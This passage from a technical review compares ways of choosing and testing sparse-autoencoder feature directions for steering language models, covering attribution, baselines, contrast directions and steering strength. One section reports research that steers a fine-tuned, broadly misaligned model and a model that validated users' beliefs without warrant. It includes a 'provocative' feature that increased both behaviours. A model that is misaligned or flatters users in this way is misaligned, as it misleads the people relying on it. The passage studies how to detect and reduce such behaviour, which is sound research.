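| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |

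In the last example, the regression is exactly right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be, because the curve gets flatter as $x$ falls towards zero. The decomposition therefore explains why the two estimates disagree, but it can't show that the attribution is better. Showing that requires carrying out interventions and comparing the estimates with the measured effects.

### The tilt towards high variance

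For one kind of data the Stein residual vanishes, and there statistics reveal a good deal about interventions. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is normally distributed with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The normal density satisfies $(x-\mu)\,p(x) = -\sigma^2 p'(x)$, so integrating by parts gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, F(x)) = \int (x-\mu)F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2\int F(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[F'(x)]$$

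With many dimensions, the same argument gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(x, F(x)) = \Sigma\,\gamma$$

The covariance between activation and output is the mean gradient multiplied by the covariance of the activations. A direction computed from this covariance therefore tilts from the mean gradient towards the directions in which activations vary most.

If the output is $y = a + 5b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the independent coordinates used earlier, with variances 100 and 1, then the gradient is $(1, 5)$. The covariance with the output is $(100, 5)$, which points almost entirely along $a$. A step of length 1 changes the output by 5.1 along the gradient but by only about 1.2 along the covariance direction. Other statistics weight the coordinates differently. Covariance is twenty times as large for $a$ as for $b$, while correlation is twice as large and the regression slope is a fifth as large. For a yes-or-no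 target, the difference in mean activation between the two classes is the covariance divided by a constant, so it weights the coordinates as covariance does.

The tilt can be useful. A step of one standard deviation changes the output by 10 along $a$ and by 5 along $b$. Among all edits of a given size, measured in standard deviations instead of absolute length, the first-order effect is largest along $\Sigma\gamma$, the covariance direction. A researcher who wants to keep activations within their usual range could reasonably prefer this direction, while the gradient suits one who wants the largest effect from the shortest vector.

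If the activations are normally distributed and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is invertible, then $\gamma = \Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$. Regressing $y$ on all the coordinates at once therefore corrects for the coordinates' variances and correlations, and recovers the mean gradient from data alone. This requires more prompts than there are coordinates, and SAE features are far from normally distributed because they are zero most of the time.

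### How large the gap is

Guo and colleagues measured the gap on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks include recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, subtracting two-digit numbers, and working out which of two people in a sentence received an object. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They compared only prompts with the same answer and length; a regression on a whole task would mostly have measured differences in answer and prompt length.

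| Model | Feature-task pairs | Median attribution, as a share of the slope | Sign of ablation effect correct: gradient / regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% / 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% / 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% / 35% |

For the features that FDFI selected, the regression slope typically overstated the first-order effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each at least about half the size of the slope. The slopes are noisy because each group has so few prompts, and noise alone could make them look too large. Guo and colleagues checked this by simulating what they would have seen if the true slopes equalled the attributions. In all 20,000 simulations, for every model, the median share was higher than the one they observed. The evidence that slope and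 attribution often have opposite signs is weaker. The signs differed in 22–36% of pairs, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 pairs where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

The sign comparison in the last column, which uses real ablations of single features, makes the regression look worse than it is because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as an error. Scores of 17–35% therefore don't show that the regression is systematically wrong about direction, even though guessing would get 50%. The regression uses only the final position, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, and many features fire only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, 29–37% of pairs had a non-negligible attribution but a regression prediction of practically zero, almost always for this reason. Among the 331 pairs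 where neither estimate was negligible, the two estimates agreed in sign for 217.

A regression on scores averaged over all positions avoids this problem. When Guo and colleagues tried it, the share of pairs for which the regression missed the edit fell to at most 2%. It still overstated attributions several-fold and gave the opposite sign in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model. The choice of positions therefore explains only part of the regression's errors.

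The gradient also predicted the size of ablation effects better than the regression did. Its average error was about 8% of the regression's on GPT-2, about 3% on Llama, and less than half on the two Gemma models. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama, but only at 0.60 and 0.57 on the Gemma models, where it usually gives the right direction but only a rough estimate of the size.

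These predictions used each prompt's own gradient. Using the average gradient instead made them less accurate on all four models, because it leaves out the covariance between the edit and the gradient. For 17–52% of pairs, depending on the model, that covariance contributed more to the ablation's attribution than the product of the average activation and the average gradient did.

### Choosing features by attribution

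A biased prediction may still rank features correctly, so Guo and colleagues also compared six rules for selecting features. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used each rule to select up to ten features, ablated those features together on held-out prompts, and measured the absolute change in the answer's log-probability.

The attribution sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by regression slope in all 28 cases. They beat sets chosen by the difference in mean activation in 24 and by FDFI in 23. But on Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had larger effects than the attribution sets on average, by 0.21 standard deviations of the log-probability, and the difference in means did about as well as attribution. Averaged over all models, the attribution sets had larger effects than the FDFI sets by 0.49, but the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 1.44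 after allowing for the choice of tasks. These experiments don't settle whether attribution selects better than FDFI.

The comparison also favours attribution in one respect. The attribution rule selects the set whose predicted effects have the largest sum, so it tends to choose features that all push the answer the same way. The other rules rank features by the absolute size of a score, which may put features that raise the answer's probability in the same set as features that lower it. Their effects would partly cancel when the features are ablated together. A fairer test would restrict every rule to features that push the answer the same way.

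Guo and colleagues point out that a larger effect on the answer isn't necessarily a better intervention. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, ran a test closer to practical use. They started with a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. From prompts that only sometimes produced misaligned answers, they collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one not. They chose the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature separately and had GPT-5 grade the resulting text.

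More of the attribution-selected features could steer the misaligned model away from misalignment, or the aligned model towards it, and their average effect was larger. The same happened in another model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative" ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also steered towards each behaviour more strongly than any other tested feature, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

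This is useful evidence because the outcome is freely written text rather than the probability of one fixed answer. But the two lists differ in more than their scoring rule. The attribution list comes from comparing two kinds of answer from one model, while the activation list comes from comparing two models, and fine-tuning may have changed many features unrelated to the behaviour. Some of the attribution list's advantage could therefore come from comparing answers within one model rather than from using the gradient.

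### Where first-order estimates break down

Attribution is a first-order estimate, so it became less accurate as Guo and colleagues steered more strongly. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the measured effect matched the attribution almost perfectly. This match mainly shows that they computed the gradient correctly, since steps this small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

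A more realistic step is as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At that size, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own value for 4–24% of the FDFI-selected pairs, depending on the model. At five times that size, it was wrong by more than half for 65–74%. Attribution also became less useful for choosing features as steps grew. In this test, a score succeeded if it gave its top rank to the feature with the strongest measured response per unit of steering. Across 28 combinations of model and task, random choice would succeed about three times. Attribution succeeded in all 28 for steps of one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. FDFI never succeeded in more than 4.

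The main source of error is curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect of an edit $\Delta$ one step further:

$$F(x+\Delta) - F(x) = \nabla F\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top(\nabla^2 F)\,\Delta + \text{remainder}$$

The middle term grows with the square of the edit, and computing it takes one more backward pass. In the $x^2/4$ example, it adds exactly the missing 1/2. When this term is large relative to the first-order estimate, that estimate may be unreliable. In transformers, the curvature that produces this term comes mostly from the layers after the edit and very little from the edited component, so examining that component alone won't reveal the problem.

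Zhang and Wang mostly studied attention heads, the separate units that make up a transformer's attention layers. For the five heads with the largest real effects, attribution's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of effects, depending on the model and task. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th of 144 by its real effect but 27th by attribution. Attribution was much more accurate for SAE features. At two layers of GPT-2, on the task of identifying who received an object, attributions for about 2,500 features per layer correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the real effects of patching. One likely reason is that exchanging a single feature is a small edit.

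That result may not carry over to other models and tasks. For attention heads, recalling facts was the hardest kind of task, with errors of 52% on Gemma-2-2B and 61% on Gemma-2-9B. Guo and colleagues also found the weakest correlation between predicted and real ablation effects on these two models. The second-order correction doesn't fully solve this. Applied in five smaller steps, it reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 4% for identifying the recipient, but only from 53% to 49% for recalling facts.

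## Tests against known features, random directions and contrast directions

An SAE direction's effect on a model can look strong or weak depending on what we compare it with. In a small artificial network, researchers know the true features and can compare the SAE features with them. In a real model, they have to use random directions or directions from another method, such as a difference of means. The result can then depend on how they sample the random directions and how strongly they steer.

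### A toy network with known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a network that takes a list of 32 numbers, each of which is zero 95% of the time. The network squeezes the list into eight dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is therefore the direction that represents input $i$. Bal penalised errors on some inputs more than errors on others, and the network learned to represent the 22 most important inputs and drop the other 10. The directions for those 22 inputs are the true features.

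Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on $h$, and matched each true feature to the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest *cosine similarity* to it, ignoring sign. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A true feature counted as recovered if its match had a similarity of at least 0.90.

In the ablation test, Bal presented inputs that contained only true feature $i$, set the matched SAE feature to zero, and measured how far output $i$ fell. In the steering test, Bal forced the SAE feature on while the true feature was absent, and measured how far output $i$ rose. *Specificity* is the change in the target output divided by the average change in the other outputs. At a specificity of 1, the target moves only as much as the other outputs do on average.

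Bal tested one good SAE, with four active features per input, and one deliberately poor one, with 13. In the first version of the experiment, 17 of the 22 matched features in the poor SAE had no effect when ablated, because they were never active when their true feature was present. The same was true of 2 of the 22 in the good SAE. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.66.

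The figure of 17 in 22 (77%) overstates the problem. Bal's abstract treats all 17 as having passed the 0.90 bar, but in the detailed account only one did, at 0.92. The other 16 matched too poorly to count as recovered by the usual standard.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with software settings that make the computation exactly repeatable, and audited them again:

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
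| True features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the SAE feature never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 134 (107–167) | 68 (22–106) |
| Median steering specificity (95% interval) | 38 (33–42) | 17 (14–21) |
| Correlation of similarity with log ablation specificity | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The share of recovered features that never fire is now 17% in the poor SAE and 9% in the good one, but these rates could easily change in another run. The poor SAE recovered 18 of 22 true features here, whereas the same settings had recovered only 11% on average over three earlier seeds. Running the same code on Windows changed the poor SAE's counts to 19 recovered and 4 silent. The re-audit did confirm that an almost perfect match can belong to a feature that never fires, since both silent matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999.

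They arise because the toy network stored some pairs of true features as opposite directions, such as $W_8 \approx -W_1$, which adds little error when the two rarely occur together. The SAE learned one decoder direction for the pair, and this direction matches both true features if we ignore sign. Because the encoder cannot output negative values, the SAE feature fired every time for true feature 1 and never for true feature 8. Ablating the SAE feature had a specificity of 535 for feature 1 and no effect on feature 8, but steering with it in reverse raised feature 8 with a specificity of 310.

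The network represents feature 8 along the SAE feature's direction by construction, and pushing along that direction works. Bal calls such SAE features "causally inert", but this one fails only as a detector.

Bal's first steering code would have hidden this, because it always pushed in the positive direction. On a small test model with a reversed match, that push drove the output below zero and the ReLU clipped it, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Bal found the error when a test for a positive effect failed, and rewrote the code to require the user to specify the sign.

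In a forum summary, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Bal says the result is not a claim about production SAEs. The rates don't transfer. When Bal audited one layer of GPT-2 small with a published SAE, the true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated each one as a difference of means between eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven SAE features never fired. Median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, with intervals that include 1. That could mean the SAE features are much less precise than in the toy network, or only that the estimated concept directions are poor. But the sign problem should carry over, since any encoder that outputs only positive values has it.

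### Which random directions?

In a real model, the usual control is a random direction of the same length. In a 2024 interim report from Apollo Research, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel predicted that a push towards a feature would change GPT-2's output at a shorter length than a random push would. They had no known features, so they tested the difference between two real activations instead, and the prediction held.

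There was a flaw in the comparison. For an activation $x$ and another vector $x'$, they pushed along $x' - x$, and

$$x + t(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'$$

so the push also deletes a share $t$ of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that pushes containing this subtraction changed the output more than pushes without it. An SAE feature's decoder direction doesn't subtract the original activation, so a baseline that does is unfairly strong.

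Lee and Heimersheim replaced uniformly random directions with differences between pairs of random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. These *covariance-matched* directions tend to point where activations vary most. Uniformly random directions are a weak control in GPT-2 because an SAE direction could outperform them merely by pointing along a direction of high variance.

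A covariance-matched baseline is stricter than a uniformly random one only in some models. In the earlier example, the output is $y = a + 5b$, where $a$ has variance 100 and $b$ has variance 1. A push of length 1 changes $y$ by 3.6 (root mean square) if its direction is uniformly random, but by only 1.8 if it is covariance-matched, because it then points mostly along $a$. An SAE direction with an effect of 2.5 would therefore fall below the uniformly random baseline but above the covariance-matched one. In GPT-2, as described earlier, covariance-matched directions have the larger effect.

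Lee and Heimersheim added each direction to GPT-2 small's activations before layer 6, over about 2 million tokens, and measured the average KL divergence from the original predictions. They tried lengths up to 101; for comparison, two real activations are about 82 apart on average. They chose SAE features at random from those that activate on some text but not on the text being tested. The experiment therefore measures influence, but gives little evidence about whether the model uses these directions on text where they do occur.

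SAE features always had more effect than uniformly random directions. Whether they had more effect than covariance-matched directions depended on the type of SAE and how many features it used per token. Features from sparser SAEs had more effect. That might mean sparser SAEs find directions that are more important to the model's computation, but Daniel Lee points out in a longer account that their features may lie closer to the directions of greatest variance. The covariance-matched baseline accounts for variance on average, but not for the variance along each feature's direction.

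Features from end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise changes in the model's output, were no more influential than standard ones. With about 30 active features per token, SAEs trained only on the output had the least influential features of the three kinds tested. For short pushes, standard features also had more effect than features from SAEs trained on both the output and later activations, but the difference shrank as pushes got longer. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over the space and so point less towards the directions in which activations vary. They also warn that matching the SAEs by number of active features may be unfair, because an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number.

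Preserving the output requires the right combination of features on each token. Adding one unused feature on its own tests something else, so I don't think the result shows that end-to-end training fails to find what the model uses.

The choice of baseline had already misled researchers about SAE errors. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, and he called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result, but found that covariance-matched pushes of the same length changed the predictions roughly as much as the SAE errors did, though this varied considerably between layers. The errors had looked pathological mostly because they were compared with directions in which activations hardly vary.

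Another control randomises parts of the SAE itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which key parts keep their random starting values. One such baseline explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE. Beating a random direction in a steering test therefore doesn't show that an SAE would beat a partly random dictionary in a reconstruction test, or vice versa.

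### Matching the size of the push

Two directions can be compared fairly only if the pushes along them are equally large. As the example of $a$ and $b$ showed earlier, the same directions can rank differently depending on whether size is measured in absolute length or in standard deviations.

Adding a vector usually also changes the length of the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this by rotating the activation $x$ towards a direction $d$:

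$$x(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,x + \sin(\alpha)\,\|x\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

Here $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $x$. The activation keeps the same length at every angle $\alpha$, so any difference in response comes from the direction.

Small rotations have almost no effect on later layers. Researchers call the range where this holds an *activation plateau*, and it may be a form of error correction. Under superposition, each active feature overlaps slightly with many others, and a model that computes with them has to ignore this interference while still responding to real features. If the plateau is error correction, it should take a smaller push to leave it along a real feature than in a generic direction.

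Artificial activations assembled from SAE features don't fully reproduce this behaviour. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), even those built to match the statistics of real feature combinations lacked the plateaus found around real activations.

### Contrast directions against SAE directions

A *contrast direction* is the difference between mean activations on two sets of matched prompts, for example from English to Mandarin. In preliminary tests on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, contrast directions left the plateau after much smaller rotations than SAE directions did. This held for English to Mandarin in all three models, and in Gemma also for male to female and Python to Haskell. In most cases SAE directions behaved much like random directions, which in these tests were differences between activations on unrelated texts. Results were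 similar whether the SAE features were the most active on the prompt, chosen at random, or responsive to the other language.

The contrast directions had an advantage because they came from pairs of prompts that differed in exactly the respect under test, and the experiment then pushed similar prompts from one side to the other. The size of the response in later layers does seem to be related to steering's effect on the output. Ferreira da Silva reports that in Qwen3, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% for a rotation of about 20 degrees, close to where the response of later layers peaked.

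Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then used a different measure, which gives SAE features a better result. They compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the angles at which the separate directions break the plateau, and $\varphi$ sets the mixture, they fit the angle $\alpha$ for the mixture with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

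With $p = 2$, a mixture works as well as the directions it combines. With $p > 2$, it needs a larger push, by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ for an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions.

The value 2 matters because the response is then a quadratic form, like the sensitivity-weighted error, and has at most $d$ separate directions to which it can give special weight. Superposition requires more features than that, so a model that singles out all of them needs $p > 2$. In Gemma-2-9B, with pushes at layer 2 and the response measured at the second-to-last layer, the averages were:

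| Directions | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Optimised for effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Random differences of activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |
| Greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |

The last column applies the formula to each mean. The effect is small even for contrast directions, but consistent. Random differences of activations are the strictest control, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them exactly like contrast directions except that the paired texts had no concept in common. SAE features have higher values than this control.

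The directions "optimised for effect" come from MELBO, which searches for the direction that most changes later activations. This search did not produce a higher $p$ than reconstruction training did, though the intervals overlap too much to rank the two. The directions of greatest variance, found by principal component analysis (PCA), were no different from random ones. An SAE whose features only followed those directions would presumably also have a $p$ near 2, so the PCA result is some evidence that SAE features capture more than variance.

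Both sets of results can be true. The formula divides each direction's angle by its own breaking point, so $p$ does not measure how large a push the direction needs. An SAE feature may need as large a push as a random direction and still work better than a mixture of SAE features. The later test also selected features differently, using only the 33 most active from one SAE at one layer. Results from the paper's other five models confirm the finding for contrast directions but not for SAE features.

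A high $p$ does not identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen to maximise $p$ did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later tried the measure on directions from Anthropic's J-lens, which assigns a direction to each token, and found no sign that they were privileged in Qwen3.6-27B. Since the J-lens seemed to work well in other respects, this result lowered the researchers' confidence in both methods.

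Contrast directions aren't reliably strong outside language models either. In the vision experiments of *From Activation to Intervention*, the difference in means between images with high and low activation of a target feature produced almost no controllable response, and it changed the target feature only slightly more than it changed other features. The quality of a contrast direction depends on the examples used to compute it, and images that differ in one feature's activation usually differ in many other ways.

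### Fifteen dictionaries for one target

The comparisons so far have used only a few dictionaries each. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Ihor Kendiukhov trained fifteen and used steering vectors of the same length from all of them. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from an image and a map that marks where the survey detected an object. Shifting the map by 25 pixels while the image stayed the same cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by a median of 79%. Kendiukhov steered the model to try to undo this drop.

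Kendiukhov took the SAE features that were much more active under a correct map than under a shifted one, built a steering vector from them, and rescaled it to the length of the difference of means. *Recovery* is the share of the lost brightness that the vector restores. The dictionaries had 2,048, 8,192 or 32,768 features, with 16, 32 or 64 active at a time, and for each size Kendiukhov trained two extra copies from other random seeds. At the strength fixed in advance, the results on 192 held-out objects were:

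| Steering vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| PCA, three sparsity levels | 68.1–73.4% |
| Random | 13.4% |

Only two of the fifteen SAEs beat the difference of means, which takes a single subtraction. All fifteen beat the random vector, so testing against that control alone would make the method look clearly successful.

The SAE with the best reconstruction left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5%. The best SAE for steering had the worst reconstruction, with 6.7% unexplained, and only 10.5% of its features were ever active. Across all fifteen SAEs, unexplained variance and recovery correlate at about 0.33, so SAEs with worse reconstruction did, if anything, slightly better. With so few SAEs, this is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

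Changing the seed could affect the result as much as changing the method. Three SAEs with 2,048 features and the same sparsity, but different seeds, recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Some of this spread may come from the hardware, because repeated training runs on it differ slightly even with the same seed. A comparison based on one SAE could therefore have made SAEs look better or worse by chance.

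Even when the vectors being compared have the same length, researchers must choose that length, and the one that gives the highest recovery may not be the one at which direction matters most. In a separate experiment on the same model, the difference of means recovered 46% at the chosen strength, against 5% for a random vector. Doubling the strength raised these figures to 89% and 66%, so the advantage over random fell from 41 points to 23.

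It is unclear how far the sweep's results apply to language models. The sweep covers one layer and one target, and the target suits a difference of means unusually well because a single controlled change separates the two sets of activations. The training data for the SAEs and PCA included both sets, so that change probably accounts for much of the variance, which would help explain why PCA did so well. Kendiukhov also chose SAE features by their difference in activation rather than their measured effect, so some of the dictionaries that steered poorly may contain better features than the ones chosen.

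## Features whose effects change with context and steering strength

Most of the comparisons so far average a direction's effect over many texts, which hides whether the effect was consistent. A feature can change the output greatly in every context and still be a poor way to control it, because the change differs from one context to the next.

The first-order formula for ablation is $\Delta y \approx -z_i\,J\,d_i$. The direction $d_i$ is the same in every context and $z_i$ only scales it, but the later layers' response $J$ depends on the rest of the prompt.

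### Comparing one feature's effects across contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each of up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active, they ablated the feature and recorded the change in the logits as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token.

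They measured these changes from the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, not from the original activation $x$. After ablation, the model runs on $\hat{x} - z_i d_i$. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ as the reconstruction error, the two possible comparisons are

$$(\hat{x} - z_i d_i) - \hat{x} = -z_i d_i, \qquad (\hat{x} - z_i d_i) - x = -z_i d_i - e$$

Comparing with the original activation would mix in the effect of deleting $e$, which also differs between contexts and could easily exceed the effect of a weak feature. With the reconstruction baseline, however, both runs use a slightly damaged model. Adding $e$ back to both runs would avoid this damage and isolate the feature equally well. Hoang and colleagues add it back in a separate test of task accuracy.

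FEGA then rescales every change to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

If the feature always moves the logits in the same direction, $C = 1$. If the changes are spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions, $C$ is about $1/m$. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from the prompt only by raising that word's logit. Across many contexts with 20 different words to copy, its $C$ would be about 0.05, even though it does the same job every time.

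FEGA classifies a feature as having a single direction if $C$ is at least 0.8. Otherwise, it checks whether the changes lie at opposite ends of one line, form a few clusters, fit into a space of at most eight dimensions, or share an average direction with deviations in only a few dimensions. It classifies a feature as diffuse if there is positive evidence that its effects spread over many dimensions. Hoang and colleagues call the geometry *undefined* if the changes fit none of these descriptions, so an undefined result is not evidence of diffuse effects.

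### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effects to depend on what the feature does. A *value-like* feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whatever followed a certain pattern.

The experiments used three SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself.

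The value-like features came from RAVEL, a benchmark with prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The aim is to make the model answer "Japan" by patching in features from a prompt about Tokyo, without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. An automatic search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features per SAE for this swap.

The pointer-like features came from four tasks. In the copying task, a prompt might contain the random words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeat the first five, so that the correct next word is "enlarged". The other tasks were assigning labels to groups of words, applying made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and translating words, which also draws on stored knowledge. Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and met a similar requirement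 across prompt templates. This left 4 to 78 features for each task and SAE.

These features matter to the tasks. Ablating nine of them in the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The difference was much smaller for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating the controls. Still, ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE.

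### How many features have a single effect

FEGA requires at least eight usable contexts. Among the features that met this requirement, the results were:

| Features | Number assessed | One-dimensional | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.2% | 13.9% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 1.5% | 36.1% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.6% | 30.1% | 25.8% | 43.4% |
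| Pointer-like, ReLU | 135 | 0% | 0.7% | 21.5% | 77.8% |
| Pointer-like, TopK | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
| Pointer-like, Matryoshka | 54 | 3.7% | 1.9% | 48.1% | 46.3% |

The one-dimensional column includes features whose effects lie along one line but point in opposite directions. The table leaves out 12 value-like features whose effects formed separate clusters, and it counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it was selected.

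Only 25 of 10,632 value-like features and 3 of 239 pointer-like features had a single consistent direction. Low-dimensional effects were much more common among value-like features. Of those with a defined geometry, 36–58% had low-dimensional effects, depending on the SAE. Of the 80 pointer-like features with a defined geometry, 3 had low-dimensional effects and 74 had diffuse effects.

The selection rules probably explain part of this difference. To count as pointer-like, a feature had to be active on nearly every prompt of a task whose right answer changes from prompt to prompt, so its effects were almost certain to vary. The rule for value-like features is much looser. About a fifth of the ReLU SAE's dictionary meets it, and many of those features may have little to do with countries.

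The test for a single direction is also stricter than steering requires. It counts changes to every token in the vocabulary, so a feature that reliably raises the score of "France" can fail because it changes the scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens differently each time. The share of features that could reliably steer a particular answer may therefore be well above 1%. All the results come from one layer of one model.

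### Why the behaviour changes with strength

Even a direction with exactly the same effect on the logits everywhere can produce different behaviour at different strengths. Suppose each unit of strength adds $m_t$ to the logit of token $t$. If $p_t$ is the token's original probability, its probability at strength $\alpha$ is

$$p_t(\alpha) = \frac{p_t\,e^{\alpha m_t}}{\sum_s p_s\,e^{\alpha m_s}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_t(\alpha) = m_t - \bar{m}(\alpha)$$

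where $\bar{m}(\alpha)$ is the average of $m$ under the steered probabilities. That average rises with $\alpha$, because steering shifts probability towards tokens with larger $m$. A token's probability therefore grows until the average overtakes its own $m_t$, and then shrinks. Only the tokens with the largest $m$ keep growing.

For example, take three tokens A, B and C with $m$ equal to 0, 1 and 2:

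| Original probabilities (A, B, C) | Strength | Steered probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9.99%, 0.01% | 4.5 | 8%, 84%, 8% |
| 90%, 9.99%, 0.01% | 9 | 0%, 11%, 89% |
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 4.5 | 1%, 9%, 90% |

In the first context, steering produces B at strength 4.5 and C at strength 9, so researchers who each tested only one of these strengths would disagree about which output the direction promotes. In the other context, strength 4.5 already produces C. Behaviour that varies with strength or context therefore doesn't show that the direction's effect on the logits varies.

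Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified model, and that the peak depends on the context. They find the same pattern in eleven language models, using difference-of-means vectors. They also prove that if we add a vector at every position of a transformer and keep increasing its strength, the output eventually stops depending on the prompt, which is why very strong steering has a consistent effect.

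### Labels checked at one strength

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with it at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead tried several strengths in both directions. They had labelled one feature in Qwen3-1.7B "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest activations came from answers that denied having thoughts or emotions. They asked the model about its identity and collected 96 answers at each strength. For scale, activations at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

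| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Adding more of the direction made the disclaimers disappear, which suggests that it doesn't simply produce them. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering.

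A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B changed the voice without breaking the text. Subtracting its direction at strength 200 raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and the vocabulary stayed about as varied as before. The share with disclaimers fell only from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers used "we" and still included a disclaimer. The drop in disclaimers fits the feature's label, but the label doesn't account for the shift to "we". The Qwen result conflicts with its feature's label, but mostly in text that had already started to break down.

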